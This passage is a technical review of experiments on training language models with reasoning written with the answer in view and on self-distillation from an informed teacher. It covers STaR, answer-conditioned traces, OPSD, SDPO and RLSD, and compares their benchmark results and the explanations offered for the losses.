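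The same information hurt the clones but helped a network that had practised driving through reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a trail of past positions would be useful for reinforcement learning, even though it harmed their clones. The result fits the theories of copying, which all predict that interaction with the environment helps. But reinforcement learning also trained the network with a reward, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from practising at its own speeds.

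## Experiments on reasoning text written with the answer in view

A language model trained on written solutions can pick up the answer from the solution itself if the writer knew the answer and stated it early, much as a driving planner can pick up the human driver's earlier decisions from the car's speed. Such solutions enter training data when developers sample reasoning from a model, keep only the samples that reach the correct answer, and, for any problem where every sample failed, show the model the answer before it writes a solution.

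### STaR and the rescue of failed problems

The practice of showing a model the answer after it fails goes back to *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They wanted to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on questions with known answers but no worked solutions. When the model learned only from problems it could already solve, it stopped improving once it solved no new ones. So for each failed problem, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and had the model write reasoning for it, which they called rationalisation. They then left the hint out of the training example, as if the model had found the answer alone.

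On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it made little difference (10.1% to 10.7%), but it had made only another 0.5% of the training problems usable there. It helped most at the start of training on addition. After one round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%. The model could also learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without hints it had to master short sums before it made progress on longer ones.

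Zelikman and colleagues also saw a model copy a hint. In some runs, they left hints visible in part of the training data to preserve the model's ability to use them. One question asked where a man might be waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model's output included reasoning that people wait for flights at an airport, but its final answer was the hinted one, the train station. The model had apparently learned to treat the hint as correct even when its reasoning supported a different answer.

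### Why the filter works only without the answer

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, worked out which reasoning texts a model ought to train on. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the correct answer and $z$ a reasoning text. Let $c(z,y)$ be 1 if the text ends in the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. The model's chance of answering correctly is a sum over all the texts it might write:

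$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, c(z,y)$$

The gradient that raises the logarithm of this chance is

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x, y)\, \nabla \log p(z \mid x), \qquad p(z \mid x, y) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\, c(z,y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The model should therefore train on the texts it would write without seeing the answer, in their usual proportions, with the incorrect ones removed. Sampling without the answer and then filtering produces exactly this mixture, while sampling with the answer in the prompt produces a different one, even if every text in it is correct.

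Suppose that on a hard problem a model writes a careful derivation 90% of the time and guesses an answer first 10% of the time. The derivations are right in 20% of cases and the guesses in 5%. Of all samples, 18% are correct derivations and 0.5% are correct guesses. The filter keeps only these, so derivations make up 97% of the training data. But if the prompt contains the answer, a text that opens with it is always right, so the filter never removes it.

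TRICE, the algorithm that Phan and colleagues built on this analysis, uses answer-conditioned text only as a starting point. It stores one answer-conditioned solution for each problem. Whenever the problem comes up in training, the model writes a new solution without seeing the answer, and if that solution is correct, it replaces the stored one. Phan and colleagues had also tried training a second model that saw the answer and wrote the solutions. In one of these runs, the second model wrote almost exactly what the ordinary model would have written, then added the correct answer at the end. The two models differed by 0.61 nats over the reasoning and by 42.5 nats over the final answer (one nat is about 1.4 bits).

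TRICE scored 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR. On 27 difficult tasks from the BIG-Bench benchmark, TRICE scored 72.8% and STaR 62.0%. These gaps don't isolate the harm from hints, because STaR also trained repeatedly on one fixed set of solutions and largely memorized it. Sampling and filtering without hints scored higher than TRICE on GSM8K (77.9%) but lower on the BIG-Bench tasks (64.6%).

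STaR's version of the method is still in use. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses it as a main baseline. *See, Think, Learn* (2025) gives a model the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about an image and has it explain why the other options are wrong. The model then trains on these explanations with the answer removed from the prompt.

### The matched experiment

To measure the effect of answer-conditioning alone, Lee and colleagues had the model Qwen3-8B write two solutions to each problem under each of two prompts. The answer-blind prompt contained only the problem. The answer-conditioned prompt added the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the first correct solution from each prompt, using only the 935 problems that the model solved under both. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind solutions and another on the answer-conditioned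 ones, with the same settings. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad level) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |

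Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before this training, so training on its own answer-blind solutions did not change its score, while training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it substantially. The three runs had similar losses of 15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points. The loss was zero on the easiest of the five difficulty levels and about 20 points on the two hardest. The AIME test has only 60 problems, but each run lost at least 26.7 points on it.

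The training was very short. With batches of 48 texts, one pass through 935 texts takes about 20 updates of the model's weights. A model probably can't forget much mathematics in 20 updates, so it seems more likely that the student learned a bad habit.

The answer-conditioned student did worse partly because it sometimes failed to finish. It gave no usable answer on 7.4% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind student. Where both gave an answer, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. Its test solutions were about 29% longer than the other student's, even though its training texts were shorter. The median length of the reasoning in those texts was about 18,200 characters, against 24,700 in the answer-blind ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the answer-conditioned student never learned to derive an unknown answer and so kept writing without settling on one.

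Lee and colleagues tested whether short training texts alone could have caused the loss. They cut each answer-blind solution to the length of its answer-conditioned partner, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student, which scored 95.0%.

### Texts that state the answer early

The most visible difference between the two sets of solutions is where the answer first appears. Let $\text{pos}(c)$ be the position of the first mention of the correct answer in a reasoning text $c$, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a collection $C$ is the share of texts that mention the answer within their first fifth:

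$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2\right]$$

These are the rates of 47.4% and 26.6% given earlier for the answer-conditioned and answer-blind texts. A model that hasn't seen the answer can still mention it early if it solves an easy problem quickly and spends the rest of the text checking. An answer such as 2 can also appear by coincidence.

The students' own solutions differed less. On the 387 MATH-500 problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the answer-conditioned student's rate was 45.2% and the answer-blind student's was 35.8%. Limiting the comparison to these problems matters because a student that gets more answers wrong might also guess early more often.

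To test whether the early-answer texts cause the harm, Lee and colleagues split the 935 answer-conditioned texts by whether the answer first appears before the one-fifth mark, and trained a student on each group. Early answers might be more common on easy problems, so the team also trained students on the answer-blind solutions to the same two groups of problems.

| Problems | Answer-blind texts | Answer-conditioned texts | Loss |
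|---|---|---|---|
| 438 with an early answer in the answer-conditioned text | 94.0 | 64.2 | 29.8 |
| 497 with a later answer | 94.8 | 86.2 | 8.6 |

The early-answer texts did about three and a half times as much damage. The two losses differ by 21.2 points in this run and by 16.9 on average over three runs. Discarding the early-answer texts therefore repairs only part of the damage, raising the score from 78.9% to about 85%. Length can't explain the pattern, because the early-answer texts were longer.

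In each of the 438 early-answer texts, Lee and colleagues then deleted the line where the answer first appeared. This line was typically 302 characters long, or 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the shortened texts scored 88.8%, compared with 64.2% for one trained on the full texts, which closes 83% of the gap to the student trained on answer-blind texts. The comparison uses the run in which the early-answer group did worst (it scored 71.8% and 66.0% in two others), so the recovery might look smaller in other runs. Deleting a different line of the same length would be a useful control.

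### The instruction and the answer's visibility

Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the instruction, to separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of being told to reason toward it. One version told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. Two others, labelled "final-check" and "out-of-band", gave the answer with neutral instructions.

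| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reason toward the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive first | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Final-check | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band | 94.3 | 0.7 |

The instruction to derive first recovered 11.9 of the 16.2 lost points, and the neutral prompts recovered almost all of them. The neutral-prompt figures may slightly overstate the recovery, because those students were trained with a memory-saving version of the code. An answer-blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its only run, and against that score the neutral-prompt losses would be 2.5 and 1.9 points. Having the answer in view probably lowers accuracy by a point or two on its own, and the instruction accounts for the rest.

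Models tend to write reasoning that supports whatever answer they are given. When *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) showed a model a wrong answer in place of the correct one, the model reached that wrong answer 59.1% of the time.

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between the text the student learns from and the text it has to produce. A model that knows the answer can write a justification without searching for it. The student learns from these justifications but then has to search for answers itself. Earlier work had suggested that models learn better from text similar to their own. In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), models trained on their own correct solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones, possibly for this reason.

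The line-removal result fits only part of this explanation. If the whole text were a poor model of searching, deleting 1.4% of it should not repair most of the damage. The remaining 98.6% came from the same prompt and still justified a known answer, yet a student could learn from it fairly well.

The answer-first rate alone doesn't explain the harm either. A student trained on the answer-blind solutions to the 438 early-answer problems scored 94.0%, even though those solutions had an answer-first rate of 48.9%, slightly above the 47.4% of the full answer-conditioned set. So an early answer can be harmless, presumably when some work comes before it. The two kinds of text differ more at the very beginning. Over all 935 problems, the answer appeared in the first twentieth of 41.9% of the answer-conditioned texts, compared with 13.3% of the answer-blind ones.

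The evidence therefore suggests that the harm comes from answers stated before the reasoning that would justify them. From a line that states the answer early, the student could learn to write such lines itself, and so to guess early. It could also learn how a text continues once the correct answer is in its input, as in the earlier example of the 1,000-token solution. Deleting the line removes both problems, so it can't show how much each one matters. Researchers could separate them by leaving the line in the input but not training the student to produce it.

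### Code, other models and rescued problems

The same experiment in programming gave a smaller loss. Qwen3-8B solved short Python exercises with and without a reference solution in view, and Lee and colleagues kept 379 matched pairs in which both programs passed all the tests. On the benchmark MBPP+, the answer-conditioned student solved 58.8% of the problems and the answer-blind student solved 68.3%. The loss ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points over three runs. On a second benchmark, HumanEval+, the loss was 9.2 points, only 1.6 times its standard error. The first fifth of the reasoning repeated a fragment of the reference solution word for word in 13.0% of the answer-conditioned texts and 1.3% of the answer-blind ones. As before, shortening the answer-blind texts made no difference.

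The texts also harmed students that hadn't written them. Answer-conditioning lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 14.8 points when it trained on solutions from an Nvidia model, and by 10.2 points when it trained on solutions from GLM-Z1-9B. Length may explain a small part of the second drop, since shortening the answer-blind GLM texts lowered the score from 93.0% to 90.9%. A smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 6.9 points on average when trained on Qwen3-8B's texts, but this average means little because the three runs gave losses of 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0.

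In all eight models that trained on their own solutions, the answer-conditioned version scored lower than the answer-blind version, by 1.2 to 29.8 points. The shift in answer-first rate largely predicted the size of the gap. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after answer-conditioned training and 89.7% after answer-blind training. A developer who compared the answer-conditioned student only with the untrained model would count the hints as a success and miss the larger gain from answer-blind training.

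All of these experiments give the model the answer even for problems it could solve without it, whereas STaR gives hints only after a failure. Lee and colleagues imitated STaR by training one student on correct answer-blind solutions and another on the same solutions plus "rescued" ones, which were written with a hint after a failure. The rescued solutions lowered scores even though they were correct and covered new problems. For Qwen3-8B, they made up 45.8% of the combined set and lowered the score from 95.2% to 91.2%. For the DeepSeek model, they made up 27.6% and lowered it from 92.2% to 90.7%. Qwen3-8B lost 4.0 points, less than the 7.4 that a 45.8% share of the full 16.2-point loss would predict, possibly because the rescued problems also taught the student something.

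The answer-conditioned student showed no clear loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the answer-blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-conditioned one 40.2%. On part of the general-knowledge test MMLU, they scored 54.8% and 54.0%, respectively. Lee and colleagues say this is because such tests need little derivation. That seems right for much of MMLU but doubtful for GPQA-Diamond, where many questions take several steps of calculation. Another possibility is that a habit learned from 935 mathematics problems shows up mainly on similar problems.

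The size of the losses probably depends on the training settings, which lowered some models' scores even when the text was written without the answer in view. Training on this answer-blind text lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 77.8% to 65.8%. Phi-4-reasoning fell below 5% with both kinds of text, and Lee and colleagues left it out of their analysis. Six of the eight models in the comparison were trained only once on each kind of text. The main result for Qwen3-8B is well supported, but milder training settings or a much larger dataset could give a different figure.

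### Gains in question answering

The nearest independent evidence, by contrast, favors including reasoning written with the answer in view. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, where each question requires combining facts from several supplied passages. One student trained only on the model's own correct reasoning. Another followed a STaR-style recipe, which includes texts written with the answer as a hint. The STaR-style student got 51.0% of MuSiQue answers exactly correct, against 42.6% for the other student. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test it hadn't trained on, it scored 61.3% against 52.1%. The STaR-style recipe also did better on both tests for three other students, including two from a different model family.

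This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer-conditioning. Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 34.2% of the MuSiQue test questions right, so hints make many more training questions usable. Those extra questions could help the student more than the hints hurt it. The STaR-style student also did worse than the untrained model on QuALITY, a long-document reading test (58.7% vs. 62.3%).

Li and colleagues tested a more careful kind of rescue, in which a separate model repaired the student's reasoning when its draft ended in a wrong answer. This model received the draft, the passages and the correct answer. Without the repairs, but with the same questions, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 68.6% to 62.6%, while the score on MuSiQue itself hardly changed (58.4% to 57.7%). Text written with the answer in view clearly helped here, at least on new kinds of questions.

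Room for improvement can't fully explain why this result differs from the one in mathematics, because the DeepSeek model also had room to improve and still lost 1.5 points from rescued problems. The supplied passages may matter more. A repaired text can show the student which passages to connect, and the student will also have passages to connect when it is used, whereas a student solving mathematics problems has to produce every step itself. The passages make the extra information easier to reconstruct, which is the condition Robert and Qader proposed for safe privileged information.

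Starting from the student's own draft also seems important. When the rewriting model had the same access to answers but not the draft, the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA dropped to 48.3%, below the untrained model's 51.6%. That comparison also changed the texts for questions the student had answered correctly, where the rewriting model didn't receive the answer as a separate hint, so answer-conditioning alone can't explain the drop.

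The method could let leaks through when it chooses among candidate texts. It gives each text to a frozen copy of the student, along with the question and passages, and prefers the texts that make the copy most confident of the correct answer. A text that simply states the answer would do well on this check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that passing the check doesn't establish that a text's individual steps are correct.

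### Prompts that hide the hint

Some developers try to keep the benefits of showing the model the answer while preventing it from mentioning that answer. *IdeaAnchor* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to do this on a task with no single correct answer. The student reads summaries of a few related papers and proposes a research idea. The privileged information is a list of criteria taken from a real paper that built on that earlier work. Qwen3-8B first writes proposals with the criteria in its prompt, then trains on those proposals with the criteria removed from the prompt.

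They generated 50 proposals for each of seven prompts, five for each of ten problems. They counted a leak when a proposal quoted the criteria or referred to them, for example with "the rubric says". Another model judged how many of the criteria the proposals met.

| How the prompt used the criteria | Proposals with a leak | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Stated them directly, with no protection | 50 of 50 | 84% |
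| Presented them as the model's own knowledge | 0 | 100% |
| Reduced each to a keyword | 0 | 52% |
| Turned them into qualities of a good proposal | 2 | 100% |
| Used them to revise an independent draft | 2 (false alarms) | 100% |
| Introduced them through exploration, reflection and refinement | 2 (false alarms) | 96% |
| Gave only the weight of each kind of criterion | 1 | 70% |

Each of the six protective prompts removes nearly all the open references. The differences among the prompts are too small to rank them, since even zero leaks in 50 proposals is compatible with a true leak rate of several percent.

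However, the count covers only visible references. In the version that presents the criteria as the model's own knowledge, the prompt states that the model has already noticed certain gaps in the literature and believes in a certain direction. The resulting proposals met every criterion and contained the privileged information without saying where it came from. In the mathematics experiments, the harmful line stated an answer before the work that would support it, and a search for phrases like "the rubric says" would miss it.

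Training on these proposals raised the share of criteria the student met on new problems from 10.9% to 16.3%. Proposals by GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model that saw the criteria without this disguise, raised it to 21.7%, but the larger gain could be due to the stronger model. Chen and colleagues compared the seven prompts only by the proposals they produced and didn't train a student on each set, so it is unknown whether hiding the hint makes the text better to learn from.

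## Experiments on self-distillation with an informed teacher

In informed self-distillation, the student never trains on text generated with access to the answer, so the reference answer can influence the student only through the teacher's probabilities.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced the method as on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. For comparison, they trained the same models directly on the solutions and, separately, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each problem and makes the correct ones more likely. The table gives average accuracy in percent on three mathematics competitions.

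| Model | Before training | Trained on solutions | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

OPSD scores highest at every model size when each method is judged by its best checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). At step 100, OPSD's gain over the starting model is 5.4 points for the smallest model but only 0.2 and 1.6 points for the other two. The tests are also noisy, because a competition such as AIME has only 30 problems. Robert and Qader warn that two runs of the same model can differ by as much as 15 points. Zhao and colleagues removed much of this noise by averaging over 12 responses per problem, but picking the best checkpoint by its test score still inflates the result.

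OPSD takes less compute than GRPO because it needs only one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) later ran both methods for 50 steps on Qwen3-1.7B. OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and GRPO took 114. Their accuracy was similar, rising from 34.0% to 38.0% with OPSD and 37.1% with GRPO. With the 4B and 8B models, OPSD ended nearly three points below GRPO and below the starting model.

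In the original experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the teacher and student used different modes of Qwen3 during training, which turned out to matter a great deal. Qwen3 models can answer directly or in a thinking mode, in which they first write a long, exploratory chain of reasoning. The student wrote its training responses directly, the teacher scored them in thinking mode, and the finished student took its tests in thinking mode. The teacher therefore differed from the student in both its mode and its access to the reference.

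*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a closely related method, SDPO, for tasks that provide feedback on why an attempt failed. If the student's program crashes, the teacher's input includes the error message, along with a working program if another of the student's attempts succeeded. On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO scored higher in biology with both models.

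SDPO's teacher gets no solution from outside, so the teacher's extra information should be easier for the student to reconstruct. However, when the student's response is correct, that response goes into the teacher's prompt as the correct solution. The teacher can then predict each word by copying it from the prompt, so the training step mostly makes the student more likely to produce the same response again.

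Including the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt caused a similar problem. The trained student scored 48.3% when the prompt contained error messages and successful attempts, and 44.5% when it also contained the failed attempt. Hübotter and colleagues also had the teacher write programs itself. Its programs produced the same test output as the failed attempt 30.0% of the time when that attempt was in the prompt, and 10.1% of the time when it wasn't.

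### References to a missing solution

Yang and colleagues, in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and found that it began to cite a reference solution that was not in its prompt. In one example, the model had to decide whether a sample mean was close to a population mean. It assumed nine prices because "the reference solution uses 9 values", and later noted that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted its own calculation.

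Such references became more frequent throughout 100 steps of training. Accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly and then levelled off near its starting value, whereas in ordinary on-policy distillation it fell steadily. Yang and colleagues take the stalled divergence as a sign of the mutual information that the student can't remove from the loss.

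They then compressed the teacher's signal to see whether this would stop the leak. One version kept only the teacher's most probable token at each position, and another kept only the student's. References to the missing solution still increased in both versions. These references were most common with the teacher's top token, less common with the full set of probabilities, and least common with the student's top token. Accuracy fell faster where there was more leakage.

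Yang and colleagues attribute this order to the number of tokens through which the reference can influence the update. That fits the result for the student's top token but not for the teacher's top token, which leaked more than the full set of probabilities even though it uses fewer tokens. They add that the signal is more concentrated in this case.

The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation. Zhao and colleagues' template gives the teacher the text "Here is a reference solution", followed by an instruction that begins "After understanding the reference solution". If Yang and colleagues used similar wording, keeping only the teacher's top token would make an already likely phrase certain. Training with a differently worded prompt would test this.

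The stalled divergence is also weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues measured the divergence at the start and end of training in ten models, using responses of up to 1,024 tokens. It rose in eight of them. In Qwen3-1.7B it rose from 0.142 to 0.336, while accuracy increased by 1.3 points. In Falcon-H1R-7B it fell from 0.077 to 0.054, and accuracy dropped slightly. The student's responses change during training, so the teacher scores different text at the end than at the beginning, and a change in the average divergence can come from the different text as much as from learning.

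### Training without the reference

A reference-free control repeats the training with the reference removed from the teacher's prompt. If the teacher and student use the same mode (thinking or answering directly), they are identical at the start of this control, so the student initially has nothing to learn from the teacher. If the teacher uses thinking mode and the student answers directly, they still differ, and the control can show how much of the gain comes from the mode alone.

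Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* They collected 5,319 mathematics problems and prepared six references for each, from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. All six end with the same answer, so they differ only in how much of the reasoning they contain. Qwen3-1.7B trained on 1,536 of the problems for 100 steps, with the student responding directly and the teacher in thinking mode. It was then tested in thinking mode on 384 other problems, on which it had scored about 80% before training.

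| Reference in the teacher's prompt | Average length in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 |
| Answer to another problem | 13 | 1.7 |
| Correct answer only | 13 | 2.4 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.2 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.8 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 |
| Narrative summary | 841 | 2.5 |
| Full reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 |

Students gained more than half of the largest improvement even when the teacher was given no reference, and giving it a wrong answer worked about as well as giving it none. Giving the teacher the polished solution added 1.3 points to the reference-free result (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing six references. On three outside competitions after 50 steps, the reference-free student gained about 4.1 points on average, while the student whose teacher was given the full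 trace gained 2.3.

Zhang and colleagues think the training mainly helps the student use reasoning it could already do, because the direct and thinking modes use the same weights. The gains were largest on problems that the starting model had never solved in four direct attempts but solved 62% of the time in thinking mode.

The content of the reference did make some difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution with one of the same length from another problem, accuracy fell by 1.95 points, and it fell by 2.15 points when they did the same with the key steps. A second model, SmolLM3-3B, benefited more clearly from a reference. After 50 training steps, using the full trace gave a score 2.0 points higher than using no reference, but by step 100 all the students scored below the starting model.

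The ranking also depends on the mode in which the student is tested. When Qwen3-1.7B answered directly, the reference-free student scored 10.8 points higher than the full-trace student, partly because it wrote longer responses. Researchers who tested only one mode could easily have picked the wrong reference.

### Wrong answers and unrelated solutions

Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, kept the student in direct mode for both training and testing. They trained one Qwen3-8B student on 10,000 mathematics problems and another on 10,000 science problems. The table gives the mathematics student's average accuracy in percent on four mathematics tests, and the science student's on three science tests and one mathematics test.

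| Teacher's mode | Reference | After mathematics training | After science training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 35.6 | 52.8 |
| Direct | Correct solution | 59.5 | 53.3 |
| Direct | Solution to another problem | 67.6 | 53.7 |
| Thinking | Correct solution | 59.4 | 60.7 |
| Thinking | None | 60.3 | 60.8 |

The largest gain in mathematics, 32 points, came from a teacher that had neither thinking mode nor a relevant solution. Such a teacher is very unlikely to have taught the student how to solve the problems. Qwen3 models score far lower when they answer directly than when they think, so training that only makes their responses longer or more careful could produce a gain of this size.

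Results for the smaller models were mixed. Giving a thinking teacher the correct solution helped Qwen3-4B on all three mathematics competitions and Qwen3-1.7B on two. But after science training, Qwen3-1.7B did better on all three science tests when the teacher had no reference. Shrestha and Tessier trained each student only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

They also tried to trace the reference's influence inside the training signal. Let $T$ be the teacher's probabilities with the reference, $N$ its probabilities without it, and $S$ the student's. The signal splits exactly into two parts:

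$$\log T - \log S = (\log T - \log N) + (\log N - \log S)$$

The first part is due to the reference. At the start of training, it made up 46% of the signal in mathematics and 39% in science, measured by how far it points in the same direction as the whole signal. So the reference changed the teacher's predictions substantially without helping the 8B student.

With a thinking teacher, the student's predictions moved more in the direction of the second part. The comparison looked much the same when Shrestha and Tessier computed both parts from an unrelated problem, so it is weak evidence that the student was recovering the model's thinking behaviour. For the same reason, a strong resemblance between the student's changes and the teacher's signal is poor evidence that the reference taught the student anything.

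Li and colleagues first confirmed that mode matters. They trained three Qwen3 models on direct responses with a thinking teacher, and the models' average accuracy in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. When the teacher did not have the reference, it rose to 55.4%. In their remaining experiments, they put teacher and student in the same mode, so at the start the two differed only in the teacher's prompt. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over five models.

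| Reference in the teacher's prompt | Responses up to 256 tokens | Responses up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| Unrelated problem with its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

An unrelated solution did less harm than the correct answer, but the answer's correctness mattered little in a test with whole-number answers. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when the teacher saw correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers, and to 58.9% and 56.9% with wrong ones. The lesser harm from an unrelated solution therefore may not support Robert and Qader's ranking of the bare answer as the riskiest reference.

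The contrast between the two models fits another warning from Robert and Qader, that even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models but not those of Llama or OLMo. Many of the positive results for informed self-distillation come from Qwen models.

### Three explanations of the damage

Yang and colleagues blame leakage, in which the student learns to rely on references it won't have. Their phantom solutions show that something leaks, but the results with different references fit poorly with the idea that leakage causes most of the damage. Their proof splits the loss into a removable part and a permanent part, neither of which can be negative, so the permanent part can't exceed the total loss at the start of training. Li and colleagues measured that starting loss on the students' initial responses in ten models. It averaged 0.016 when the teacher saw only the answer, 0.054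 with an unrelated solution and 0.108 with the full solution. The answer-only teacher did the most harm, even though its permanent part had the lowest upper limit at the start. The permanent part could change as the student's responses change, so this doesn't rule leakage out, but the amount of leakage at the start clearly doesn't predict the damage.

A second explanation is that the student learns from the informed teacher to express less doubt. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, attribute the decline of thinking models to their reconsidering less. Shrestha and Tessier cite similar work by Kim and colleagues, in which a teacher with rich context suppressed uncertainty and the student did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. Robert and Qader cite work in this area that found losses of up to 17% in thinking models.

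Expressing less doubt isn't always harmful. SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's on average, and usually more accurate. On one chemistry question, the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, including 25 instances of "Wait", and chose the wrong answer, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning, which seems fair for tests that resemble the training problems. But those tests wouldn't detect whether the student had become worse at recovering from mistakes on harder problems.

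In one comparison by Li and colleagues, the share of Qwen3-4B's direct responses containing "wait" fell from 31.6% to 18.2% after training with an informed teacher in direct mode, but rose to 47.0% with an informed teacher in thinking mode. The teacher's mode can therefore affect the use of such words more than the reference does. Despite the drop in "wait" with the direct-mode teacher, average accuracy over the three Qwen3 sizes barely changed (15.8% to 15.2%), though Li and colleagues counted "wait" only in Qwen3-4B.

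Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. In Qwen3-1.7B, every reference made the teacher lower the probability of words such as "wait", "but" and "check", both in the set-up that improved the student and in the one that harmed it. They then removed or reduced the training loss at these words, but the student used them about as often as before and its accuracy didn't improve. They point out that removing a penalty on doubt is not the same as encouraging it, so a stronger intervention might still work.

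The third explanation is that the informed teacher may have to score a response it would never have written, and its probabilities for such a text are not necessarily a useful training signal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced short direct responses with long thinking-mode responses during training, the gains turned into losses with all three references. The same happened to SmolLM3-3B with the full trace. The teacher, the references and the test stayed the same.

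A mismatch between training and testing modes can't explain this result, because the harmful set-up used thinking mode for both, while the helpful one trained on direct responses and tested in thinking mode. The teacher's preferences among responses are a better clue. Zhang and colleagues scored each response by averaging how much more probable each token was under the teacher than under the student. When the teacher saw the full trace, correct direct responses scored higher than incorrect ones to the same problem, but in thinking mode the incorrect responses scored higher. A student trained on its thinking-mode responses would therefore be learning from a signal that favours the incorrect ones.

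This is the most promising of the three explanations, but the experiment changed several things at once. Thinking-mode responses were much longer, and the loss still covered only the first 1,024 tokens. Extending the loss to 4,096 tokens at first seemed to add about four points, but most of that gain came from stopping at step 25 instead of step 50. When Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions at step 25, the advantage of the longer loss was less than one point.

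### Model size and earlier training

The experiments give conflicting results on how model size affects self-distillation. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. It was small for the smallest Qwen3 models, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. They suggest that a stronger model makes better use of feedback as the teacher. Li and colleagues found that stronger models generally lost more from OPSD in mathematics, though some gained slightly in programming. The two methods give the teacher different information, which may explain the conflict. All of these models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so neither trend is strong evidence about the largest models in use.

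A model's earlier training can matter more than its size. Li and colleagues trained the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, which raised its mathematics score from 7.3% to 34.7%. OPSD then reduced the score to 2.0%. The share of responses in the required format fell from 89% to 3%, and the average response more than doubled in length. GRPO applied at the same stage left the score almost unchanged at 33.7%. The released version of Qwen3-4B, which had much more training, lost only 4.4 points from OPSD. Such a collapse probably has more to do with unstable training than with the content of the reference.

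### Repairs

RLSD is the repair that Yang and colleagues propose, in which the informed teacher affects only the size of each update. The student writes eight responses to a problem, and each gets a score $A$, which is positive for a correct response and negative for a wrong one. GRPO applies $A$ equally to every token in the response. RLSD adjusts it for each token $y_t$, using the probabilities $P_T$ from the teacher and $P_S$ from the student:

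$$\hat{A}_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\ 0.8,\ 1.2)\right], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}$$

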